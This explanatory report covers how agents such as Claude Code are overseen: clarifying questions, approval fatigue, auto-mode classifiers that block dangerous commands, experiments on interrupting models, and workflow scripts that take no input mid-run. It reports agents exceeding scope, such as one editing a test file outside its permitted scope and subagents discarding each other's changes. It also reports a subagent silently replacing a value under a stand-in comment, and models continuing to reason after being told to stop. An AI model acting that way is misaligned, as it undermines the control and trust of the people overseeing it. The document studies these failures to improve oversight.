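When an agent stops to ask a question, the user doesn't have to notice the problem first. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked questions in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted, which is the opposite of Anthropic's finding. Their figure appears to count uses of a special question tool, whereas Anthropic had Claude classify why turns ended, which could also capture questions written as ordinary text. The two studies also cover different users and months. It is therefore unclear whether agents or users stop the work more often.

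Neither frequency measures whether the agent asked at the right moment. According to the table of reasons, only 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval before acting, and many more were about which approach to take. Most of these questions help the agent do what the user wants, but an agent won't ask before deleting the wrong branches if it is confident they are the right ones.

Users can also find questions annoying. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said that people dislike it when the agent finishes two of a task's five parts and asks whether to continue. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

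In February, Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to ask. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Claude still asks if the user's prompt explicitly relies on it, so a user who wants to choose between two designs should say so in the request. Claude may also ask less often under today's default than it did in the February figures.

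### Approving every action and approval fatigue

The main argument for approving every action is that the user can check it before it does any harm. Deleting a branch takes less than a second, so even a user who is watching closely may be too late to interrupt. An approval prompt also protects someone who has left the room, because the agent waits for an answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have converged on a related principle, in which the agent pauses before consequential actions and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision.

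The usual objection to approving each action is approval fatigue, where people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The same article reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns prompts off.

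A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most actions are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a separate agent reviews actions that would cross the boundary of a restricted environment. This reviewer doesn't get tired, yet according to OpenAI it approves around 99% of them.

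Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from fatigue. But they approved about 83% even near the start, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. The artificial setting probably contributed, since the testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and people guarding their own files may be more careful.

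Poor approval prompts are another likely cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt gave too little information, and some involved both. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. To judge an upload, for example, a user would need to know what the agent had put in the file earlier.

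Warning people about the risks may not help much either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were more careful about several kinds of risky action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

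In Anthropic's experiment, having a person check every action as well as the classifier would have added little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Asking for approval of every action may even reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

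Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic produced most of this evidence about its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour but wants more independent tests. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from following instructions to install a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the project.

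The experiment compared auto mode with ordinary reviewers, and a careful reviewer might do better than either. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does check each action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure. An "ask" rule forces a prompt even in auto mode, so a team could require a person to approve every command that deploys code to its live service and leave the rest to the classifier. The person would see perhaps two or three prompts a day, and would be more likely to read them.

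## Two experiments on interrupting and correcting a model midway

An agent can receive a correction in time and still fail to apply it. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the trip should start at Randyland, an art museum in the city. The agent may acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field and report the times for the old route.

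Two experiments published in 2026 measured how well models use corrections. In the first, researchers interrupted models reasoning about maths and programming problems, and late corrections lowered accuracy, sometimes severely. In the second, researchers interrupted agents working on websites, and corrections rescued many tasks that would otherwise have failed.

### Cutting into a model's reasoning

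Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This can take several minutes on a hard problem, so a user may want to cut in. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens then. (This is not the group that surveyed developers.)

The researchers first let the model finish a problem, then kept its reasoning only up to a cut point X, a fraction of the full trace. If the trace was 10,000 tokens (word fragments) long and X was 0.3, they kept the first 3,000 tokens. They then gave the model the problem, the kept tokens and an interruption, and let it continue from there. They used five cut points, from 0.1 to 0.9.

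Their main measure, A(X), is the probability that the final answer is correct after a given kind of interruption at point X. If A(0.3) is 0.6, the model gets 60% of the problems right when interrupted 30% of the way through. They also counted the tokens the model generated after the interruption, because a user who interrupts to save time gains little if the model keeps writing.

| Interruption | What the researchers inserted | What the model should do |
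|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | A marker that ends the reasoning; in a stricter version, also the opening of the answer | Answer at once from the work so far |
| Request to hurry | A note that the user wants an answer as soon as possible | Shorten the remaining reasoning |
| Changed facts | A correction to the problem | Solve the corrected problem |

The problems came from GSM8K (500 school-level word problems), the harder MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME (a difficult American mathematics contest), and LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems). For the test of changed facts, the researchers had GPT-5 alter each problem and write an update that restored the original. They then checked every pair by hand.

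In one such pair, the altered problem is to find the smallest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22, with a third side of 2. The update changes the two sides of 10 to 8, allows any whole number for the third side and changes the goal to finding the largest perimeter. The answer is now 31, with a third side of 15. A model that ignores any part of the update will probably get the answer wrong.

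The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Further tests cover two more model families and larger models, including GPT-OSS-120B. All have open weights, because the researchers needed to insert text into the reasoning and commercial services don't allow this. To test a commercial model anyway, they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its reasoning in its answer. The same failures appeared, but this arrangement is much weaker than the model's normal reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how commercial models behave.

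### Stopping early and hurrying

After a hard stop, accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning the model had already done, so a user who stops a model early gets a usable but less reliable answer. On the AIME, stopping the main models reduced accuracy mostly on problems with traces of medium length. It made almost no difference on problems with the shortest traces, and little on those with the longest, which the models mostly got wrong anyway.

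The models did not always stop reasoning when told to. After early stops on hard problems, some final answers were up to ten times as long as normal because the model kept reasoning in the answer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning often appeared as comments in the code, such as "So I'm stuck again" in a program that contains pages of them.

Leakage uses extra time and computing. Wu and colleagues also list it among the failures that account for much of the lost accuracy, but they don't give its share. In some cases it may improve the answer because the model thinks for longer, so the accuracy after an early stop may partly reflect reasoning done after the stop. The stricter version of the stop, which also started the answer, made answers to maths problems shorter but less accurate.

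The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned later. In one case it answered 12, then wrote out reasoning that led to 24. Leakage also persists in newer small models. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B continued reasoning after an early forced stop in nearly 50% of cases, and Gemma4 E4B in about 20%.

In this experiment, a hard stop is a request for an immediate answer. Leakage doesn't occur when a user cancels the run in software, because the model generates nothing further.

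Requests to hurry caused a different failure. Accuracy stayed about the same on the easier maths problems, but on AIME and LiveCodeBench some models broke off their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this panic, and their working definition is that the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context. The term refers to a pattern in the output, not to feelings.

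One example is a lottery problem in which a player picks four numbers out of ten. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize, and only one of those wins the grand prize. The chance of the grand prize, given any prize, is therefore 1 in 115. When asked to hurry, the model wrote that it had everything it needed. It then set up the right fraction but wrongly simplified it to 1 in 105. A few more lines of checking would probably have caught the error.

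Panic explains most of the damage in the worst cases, though Wu and colleagues give two different figures. In their summary of results at the 30% cut point, panic accounts for over 90% of the new errors after a request to hurry, while in the detailed results it accounts for up to 80% of the performance loss. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

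Panic was most common when the request to hurry came early. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B's panic rate was 27% at the 10% cut point, 31% at the 30% point and 5% at the 90% point. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a higher panic rate than the smaller model, 52.8% against 30.7%. At the 90% point, some models used more tokens dealing with the request than they would have needed to finish.

### Changing the facts midway

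Changed facts reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when the update came late in the reasoning. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether this fall is relative or in percentage points. If a model normally solves 80% of the problems, a relative fall of 60% leaves 32%, while a fall of 60 points leaves 20%. They also don't specify which they mean for the loss of up to 30% that they attribute to panic. They write that Qwen3-1.7B "drops its original accuracy by up to 75%" on the easier maths problems, which suggests a relative fall.

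Later updates were harder to use whether the researchers measured the cut point as a fraction of the trace or in absolute length. Waiting for the model to finish its current paragraph made no real difference.

The most common failure here was self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and continues with the original facts. It accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% cut point. GPT-5 classified the errors, and the researchers agreed with its label in 88% of the 50 cases they checked by hand. In one programming problem, the update changed the lowest score a jury could give from 0 to 1. The model went back and forth between the update and the original statement, although the researchers had written in the system prompt that updates might come and that it should use them.

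Self-doubt was more common in maths than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed little of it. Some models may therefore need no help with this problem, while others need a good deal.

It often helped to add short statements around the update, written as if by the model. Before the update, the researchers added that the model had received an update from the user. After it, they added that the model had verified the update's source and needed to revise its reasoning. For the three main models, this removed the accuracy loss on GSM8K and MATH-500. It only reduced the loss on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3 remained especially fragile on programming tasks. A reworded version worked about as well, so the exact phrasing doesn't seem to matter.

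With this prompt, correcting the model also usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming tasks, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning, even when the update came late.

The added prompt states that the model has verified the source of the update, but the model has verified nothing. This could make an attacker's message more convincing, a risk the experiment did not test. Software should therefore add such a prompt only after checking who sent the message.

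Some doubt is useful for the same reason. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted harmless, neutral or misleading text into a model's reasoning. Expressions of doubt rose sharply right after the insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended with the right answer. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a model lost nothing by accepting every update without question because all the updates were correct, but users sometimes send wrong corrections.

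### Correcting an agent on a website

An agent working on a website leaves behind filled-in forms, applied filters and open pages. To act on a correction, it may have to change these as well as its plan. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests this with 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of site: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and a system for managing a shop. The agent can call the model up to 30 times per task.

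The researchers rewrote each request so that it was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and wrote a message that put it right:

- In the addition condition, the user supplies a missing requirement, such as the starting point at Randyland.
- In the revision condition, the user corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date or product.
- In the retraction condition, the user drops a requirement that they no longer want, such as an extra search filter.

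The agent first carries out the faulty request to the end, which shows how many actions it takes. The software then replays this run and inserts the message 60% of the way through. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrives after the sixth, and the agent continues from there.

The main measure is SR(k), the share of all tasks that the agent solves within k actions of the interruption:

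SR(k) = (tasks solved within k actions of the interruption) ÷ (all tasks)

Suppose there are four tasks, and the agent solves one after 3 further actions, one after 8, one after 12 and the fourth never. SR(5) is then 25%, SR(10) is 50% and SR(20) is 75%. The measure reflects both how quickly an agent uses the correction and whether it eventually solves the task.

The six models were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Large-3 and a large Qwen3 model. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the faulty requests and the corrections, which the researchers reviewed. Writing them may have given Opus a slight advantage if it follows its own wording more easily.

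### What the correction changed for Claude Opus 4.5

Zou and colleagues compared each corrected run with an uncorrected run of the same task, in which the agent never got the message. The software still checked the uncorrected run against what the user finally wanted. Each task therefore has four possible outcomes, and the table shows how many tasks had each outcome for Opus.

| Condition | Rescued by the correction | Solved either way | Lost after the correction | Failed either way | Solved without correction | Solved with correction |
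|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 70 | 21 | 1 | 73 | 22 (13%) | 91 (55%) |
| Revision | 86 | 3 | 1 | 75 | 4 (2%) | 89 (54%) |
| Retraction | 41 | 44 | 6 | 74 | 50 (30%) | 85 (52%) |

In the addition condition, the correction raised Opus's success rate from 13% (22 of 165 tasks) to 55% (91 of 165), or by about 42 percentage points. Opus solved 21 tasks either way, 70 only with the correction, and one only without it.

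The uncorrected score is a lower bound because the agent lacked needed information. It could succeed only if its work on the faulty request also happened to satisfy the real one. This almost never happened when the request contained a mistake. It happened more often when the request was too strict, since a result that meets an unnecessary requirement may still be what the user wants.

A gain over this lower bound shows that the agent used the correction, but not how much the delay hurt its performance. To measure that, researchers would also have to give the agent the complete request at the start and compare the results. If Opus then solved 60% of the tasks, the delay would have lowered its success rate very little, whereas a result of 80% would mean the delay had lowered it a lot.

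The number of tasks Opus failed either way is almost the same in all three conditions, between 73 and 75. Many of these tasks may have been too hard for it, whatever the user asked for and when. If so, Opus used the correction in most of the tasks it could do.

The other models gained less. In the addition condition, Sonnet gained 55 tasks that it had failed without the correction, Haiku 52, DeepSeek 35, Qwen 32 and Mistral 27. Each also lost two to five tasks that it had solved without the correction. Losses were more common with retractions, where Mistral lost 10 tasks and gained only 21. Some losses may be due to chance, because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

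Most successes came soon after the correction. Opus solved about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. If an agent shows no sign of progress about ten actions after a correction, the user should probably check what it is doing rather than wait for it to recover.

Opus needed little extra work to use the correction. In the addition condition, it took about one fewer action per task than without the message and generated 138 more tokens on average. Haiku generated about 1,700 more tokens per task, most of them on tasks that it failed with or without the correction. A long burst of activity after a correction is therefore not a sign that the agent is using it well.

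### Several corrections, and late ones

In another test, Zou and colleagues started with requests that had several faults and corrected the faults one at a time. The table shows how success changed as more corrections arrived.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
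| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Each message contained information that the agent needed, so an agent with only one of the three was still working on a faulty request. The results therefore don't show that users should interrupt more often. With all three corrections (the last column), Opus solved 41.8% of the tasks, compared with 52% to 55% when a single message corrected the request. The tasks and final goals were the same, so spreading the corrections over several messages seems to have made them harder to use, although the faults also differed. A user who notices two mistakes at once would do better to correct both in one message.

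DeepSeek's fall after the third correction is only one task out of 165. Zou and colleagues interpret it as a later message interfering with earlier ones, but the difference is too small to show this. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) provides better evidence of this problem. In its test, a simulated user reveals the requirements of a programming task step by step and comments on the work. Agents usually recovered most of what the user wanted, but they also forgot requirements and broke working code as the feedback accumulated.

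The effect of timing on web tasks is less clear than in the reasoning experiment. Zou and colleagues sent the same message at four different points in the run:

| Message arrives after | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the run | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| 60% | 54.5% | 41.2% |
| 80% | 57.0% | 42.4% |
| Never | 13.9% | 13.3% |

They conclude that the strongest models do better with later corrections because they can reuse earlier work, while weaker models do worse because they have more outdated work to repair. The results for Opus fit this, as do those for DeepSeek, which fell from 30.3% at the earliest point to 24.2% at the latest. But Sonnet's decline is only eight tasks, and its score for the addition condition at the 60% point was 44.2% in the main results and 41.2% here, so differences of a few points may be chance. The published figures for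 Haiku don't help test the conclusion, because they are identical to DeepSeek's on every site at three of the four points, which is probably a copying error.

For both Claude models, a correction at any of these points was far better than none.

### Why late corrections both damage and rescue

The two experiments seem to disagree, but most of the disagreement comes from what they compared the corrected runs with.

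| | Reasoning experiment | InterruptBench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Maths and programming problems, with one answer | Web tasks of up to 30 model calls |
| Models | Open weights, mostly small | Six larger models, three of them Claude |
| When the correction arrives | In the middle of the model's reasoning | Between actions |
| Content of the correction | In maths, usually several facts at once | Usually one requirement |
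| Comparison | The right facts from the start | The correction never arrives |

Suppose a model solves 80% of its tasks if it has the right facts from the start, 50% if it gets them late and 5% if it never gets them. For the same model, the first experiment would correctly show a fall of 30 percentage points and the second a gain of 45.

Wu and colleagues ran something close to the second comparison to check that the models had not memorised the answers. They gave the models the altered problems without the updates and scored their responses against the original answers. Accuracy was nearly zero, so even a model that lost half its accuracy after a late update did much better than it would have without one. It is therefore still worth reporting a mistake noticed late.

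How easily a model can act on a correction probably also depends on the task. The agent in the map task can see that the "From" field contains the wrong place, change it and have the site recalculate the route. A model halfway through a proof has to find every step that depended on the old fact and redo those steps itself. Web tasks with lasting effects are also harder to repair, since editing a field won't change an order the agent has already submitted.

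The experiments also differ in when the update arrives. In InterruptBench it arrives at a model boundary, as steering messages normally do. The first experiment inserted it in the middle of the model's reasoning, which few users can do. A variant ended the reasoning and sent the update as an ordinary user message, which is closer to normal use. This worked slightly worse than inserting the update with the added prompt, but better than inserting it without that prompt.

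### Newer models and stricter tests

The main models in both experiments date from 2025. In several newer tests of stronger models, the files or requirements change while a programming agent is working.

In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user edited the code that an agent was working on. The edits were plausible but conflicted with the task, so the agent had to notice and resolve the conflict. Across nine models, the success rate fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. It fell by only 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 for GPT 5.5, but by 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end. Accepting whatever the user does lowers an agent's score on this test but raises it in the two earlier experiments.

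*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's state partway through a task and continues from it twice, once normally and once with a change. The changes include new requirements, edits by colleagues, corrective feedback and out-of-date test results. The experiment has 120 scenarios, each with nine possible moments for the change. The results for the best models look encouraging, but those models did much worse in a stricter test.

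All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra fell from 67.35% to 24.79%, a relative drop of 63%, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01% to 18.33%. Part of these drops comes from strict marking, because after a change an agent passes only if it finishes the task, preserves other people's work and checks the current state of the project.

Two of the recorded cases show how an agent can fail at different points:

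- In one, a reviewer asked for an item to appear at a particular place in a list. GPT-5.6 Sol read the feedback and put the item in the right place, but it also edited a test file that was outside the permitted scope. It used the correction and still failed.
- In the other, a new requirement became available during the task, but the agent had to look it up. GPT-5.6 Sol finished without looking, so it never received the requirement at all.

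The second case suggests that users should send a changed requirement directly to the agent, which is more reliable than updating a shared document and expecting the agent to reread it.

Huang and colleagues found that strong models did worse when a change came late in the task, the opposite of what InterruptBench suggested. They compared the three latest moments for introducing the change with the three earliest, counting mainly the cases where the agent succeeded both with and without the change. At the late moments, GPT-6 Astra did 20 percentage points worse, Claude Fable 5.1 15 points worse and Claude Opus 5 12 points worse. Some weaker systems did slightly better, by up to 3 points. The newer result is the better guide for programming work because it covers more systems and more moments. It may not apply to web tasks, where there is often less to undo.

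Training may make agents better at handling messages that arrive while they work. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent trained to decide what a user's message changes and which finished work remains valid. If the message changes the goal, the agent starts a new version of the task and keeps what it can still use. If the user only asks about progress, it answers briefly while the work continues. An agent that distinguishes these cases well would avoid the main drawback of OpenClaw's interrupt mode, in which any question ends the current run.

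Users can also help by removing the old conversation. In five of their systems, Huang and colleagues told the agent that something had changed, let it check the current state and then deleted the dialogue from before the change. Together these steps raised success by 6 to 9 percentage points, though it stayed below 18%. Deleting the old dialogue made the largest difference in four of the five systems. For a late and important correction, it may therefore be worth starting a new session with the full corrected request and the existing files, if the user first checks what the agent has already done.

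## Claude Code workflows: scripts that take no user input while they run

In May 2026 Anthropic released dynamic workflows, a feature of Claude Code for tasks that need more agents than one conversation can coordinate. Claude writes a JavaScript script that starts subagents, collects their results and determines what happens next. Software called the runtime then runs the script in the background. One run can start up to 1,000 subagents, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the work can last hours or days.

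Unlike the model in an ordinary session, a workflow script can't receive a correction while it runs. Any guidance the user might want to give the subagents has to be in the script or its input before the run starts.

Depending on the permission mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve every workflow, only the first one, or none. The approval prompt lists the planned phases and lets the user open the script. In auto mode, approving the first workflow also approves later ones, so the next script can start before the user has read it.

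### A short script

Anthropic gives an example script that looks for a security mistake in a website's code. Each file in one folder handles requests to part of the site, and the script looks for files that don't check who is making the request. It has four statements:

1. The first gives the workflow a name and a description.
2. The second starts one subagent and instructs it to list every code file in the folder. It also specifies the form of the answer, a list of file names, so that the script can use it. If the subagent's answer still has the wrong form after five attempts, the call fails.
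3. The third starts one subagent for each file on the list and instructs it to audit that file. If the folder has 60 files, the script starts 60 subagents, and by default up to 16 of them work at once.
4. The fourth removes any empty results and returns the rest to the main conversation.

Subagents read and write all the files, and the script only handles their answers. It can branch on those answers, for example by starting another subagent to check each reported problem and a third to repair the confirmed ones.

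The fourth statement could hide a gap in the audit. If the user stops a subagent, or it fails permanently, it leaves an empty result, which the script discards. If this happens to two of the 60 subagents, the main conversation receives 58 results and no warning about the other two files. A better script would also return the names of the files that have no results.

### What a run can wait for

Anthropic's documentation describes this restriction as "No mid-run user input". A run pauses by itself only when a subagent needs permission for an action or reaches the usage limit of the user's subscription.

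Neither pause lets the script request other input from the user. At a permission prompt, the user can only allow or refuse one action. A usage-limit pause ends automatically when the limit resets. The run pauses this way only if the reset is less than 24 hours away and it has not already waited twice. Ordinary subagents can't question the user either, because Anthropic removes the tool for doing so, even if their settings list it.

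Anthropic advises users to allow the tools a long run needs before starting it, to avoid permission prompts. In November 2026 Anthropic added a setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for a prompt, and the subagent then continues without that call. With this setting on, a run pauses on its own only for usage limits.

A script can't grant permissions on the user's behalf in auto mode. If the script tells a subagent to delete old files, the classifier that reviews the deletion doesn't treat that instruction as a request from the user. People who want unattended agents to take risky actions therefore need to set permission rules as well as write instructions.

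This limit comes from Anthropic's runtime, not from scripts in general, since other workflow software can wait for people. Cloudflare lets developers pause a workflow until someone approves the next step. *Breakpoints*, by a5c-ai, describes a similar feature in Babysitter, a third-party tool for Claude Code. When a script reaches a breakpoint, Claude asks the user a question in the chat, and the script continues once it receives the answer.

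Anthropic's remedy is to run each stage as its own workflow. Between stages, the user returns to the main conversation, where Claude can ask questions. According to Anthropic, Claude can ask up to four at a time, each with two to four suggested answers, and the software can wait indefinitely for the reply.

### What the user can still do

While a workflow runs, the user can open any subagent to see its instructions, recent tool calls and result. One key pauses or resumes the run. Other keys stop one subagent, restart one from the same instructions, or stop the whole run. To change what the subagents do, the user has to stop the run, edit the script (or ask Claude to), and relaunch it.

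Jarred Sumner used this method in May 2026 while translating Bun, a program Sumner created to run JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation used about 50 workflows over 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about two minutes after the subagents started on the 1,448 files, several working in the same folder began running commands that put aside or discarded one another's changes. Sumner had Claude add a ban on those commands to the workflow's instructions, and Claude resumed the work.

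Subagents' processes can keep running after a stop, so Claude Code won't relaunch the workflow until they have exited. This prevents two copies of the same subagent from running at the same time. Turning off the workflow feature in the settings doesn't stop a run already in progress, so it doesn't help in an emergency.

Claude Code also displays a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 subagents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens. The warning doesn't stop the run, so if nobody is looking at the screen, the workflow can continue to the limit of 1,000 subagents. Users who turn on ultracode, a setting that lets Claude decide when to use workflows, don't get the warning.

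### What runs again after a stop

The runtime saves each subagent's result, so a relaunched workflow doesn't have to repeat everything. On a relaunch, the runtime goes through the subagents in the order they started and either returns the saved result or runs the subagent again. The table applies Anthropic's current rules to a script that starts subagents A, B, C and D in that order. The last two rows assume that all four had finished.

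| Before the relaunch | Returned from saved results | Run again |
|---|---|---|
| The user stops the whole run while B is working; A, C and D have finished | A, C, D | B |
| The user stops only B, or B fails; A, C and D finish | A | B, C, D |
| The user edits the instructions for C | A, B | C, D |
| The user changes the order to A, C, B, D | A | C, B, D |

Stopping the whole run doesn't count any subagent as failed, so finished work stays valid. Stopping one subagent counts as a failure, so the runtime repeats every subagent that started after it, including those that finished. In the last row, C is now the second subagent to start, but the saved record has B second, so the runtime uses no saved results after A's.

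The difference can mean a lot of repeated work in a large run. If a script starts 400 subagents and the user stops only the tenth, a later relaunch repeats 391 of them. It may be less wasteful to let the run finish without the tenth and then do that piece separately.

A saved result records what a subagent reported, but relaunching the script does not undo what the subagent did. If C edited a file before the stop, its edits may still be there when it runs again, and if it sent an email, it could send another. Scripts whose subagents take actions outside the project should check whether each action has already happened.

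A workflow can reuse saved results only within the same session. A user who exits Claude Code can resume that session later and ask for a relaunch, but in a new session the workflow starts from the beginning. Before version 2.1.305, some finished subagents could run again even when nobody had edited the script.

### A design choice that appears after the first stage

An online shop stores prices as fractions of a dollar, which causes small rounding errors. A developer wants to convert the shop's 400 code files to use whole cents. In the first stage, subagents list every calculation that involves money. In the second, they convert the files, and in the third, they run the tests.

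The first stage shows that twelve files reprint old invoices. With the new arithmetic, some reprints would differ by a cent from the copy the customer already has. The shop could keep the old arithmetic for old invoices or print the corrected amounts. The right choice depends on what its accountant has agreed with the tax office, which isn't recorded in the code. If all three stages are in one workflow, the conversion starts before the shop can choose.

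| Approach | What happens to the twelve files | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask beforehand | Subagents follow the developer's answer | Nobody knew about the problem before the first stage |
| Write a preset rule | Subagents leave them alone and report them | The rule has to fit a case the developer did not foresee |
| Let subagents decide | Each subagent picks an option | They may choose differently, and nobody may notice |
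| Split the workflow | The developer consults the accountant, then starts the conversion | The conversion waits until someone answers |

Careful preparation reduces surprises but doesn't remove them. Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which turned the discussion into a written guide. Sumner then tried the process on three files. A design problem still appeared after the subagents had translated all the code. Sumner wanted to divide the code into about 100 parts that could compile separately, but some parts had circular dependencies. An attempt to fix this before the project started hadn't gone far enough. Sumner ran one workflow to work out where the code should go and another to move it, which is the split Anthropic recommends.

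A preset rule can cover an unforeseen case if it describes the harm to avoid. The developer could write, "If a change alters an amount that a customer has already seen, leave the file alone and report it," without knowing about the invoices. The subagents can convert the other 388 files overnight, and the developer can deal with the twelve reported files in the morning. The rule works less well if many other files depend on those twelve.

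If each subagent decides for itself, seven might keep the old amounts and five might correct them. The script can avoid this by having one subagent choose for all twelve files and include its reason in the final report. But subagents sometimes settle a question without reporting it clearly. In Bun's code for storing long file names, the translation replaced a block size of 2,048 with 64, and a comment described this as a stand-in until a later phase. The value stayed and cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, and Sumner's team had to fix it after merging the code.

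Splitting the workflow lets the developer get the accountant's actual answer but delays the conversion. If the first stage ends at one in the morning and the developer reads the results at eight, the delay is seven hours. For this migration, combining the split with the preset rule seems best, because only the twelve files have to wait.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues removed a piece of information from each of 84 task variants and gave it to the agent at different points in the run. Their results help with deciding where to split. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for one set of code repairs and two sets of tasks that used a range of tools.

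| Missing information | Given at 10% of the run | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (tool tasks) | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Which data to use (tool tasks) | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| A rule to follow (code repairs) | 81% | | 68% | 56% |

Some of these groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that questions about the goal should be asked before the run or after a very short first stage. The invoice question is closer to a question about a missing rule, where even a late answer helped. An answer between stages should help more than a late message did in this experiment, because the first stage has only read files and left nothing to undo.

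Giving subagents the question tool might not solve the problem by itself. In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, with the first question coming about halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but splitting the work into stages doesn't depend on the model recognising that it should ask.

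### How many cases a person has to foresee

A developer who can't answer during the run might try to write down what to do in every case. With one yes-or-no question there are two cases. With k questions, where no answer determines another, the number of possible combinations is

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^k

Three yes-or-no questions have 8 possible combinations of answers, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. A person who answers ten such questions during the run gives at most ten answers, and the work has to handle only the combination that occurred.

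Most tasks need far fewer rules than 2^k, because many answers affect only part of the work. The table shows how many cases the developer has to write for ten questions.

| How the answers affect the work | Cases to write |
|---|---|
| Every combination needs its own plan | 2^10 = 1,024 |
| The questions form two groups of five, and answers matter to each other only within a group | 2 × 2^5 = 64 |
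| Each answer affects only its own part of the work | 2 × 10 = 20 |
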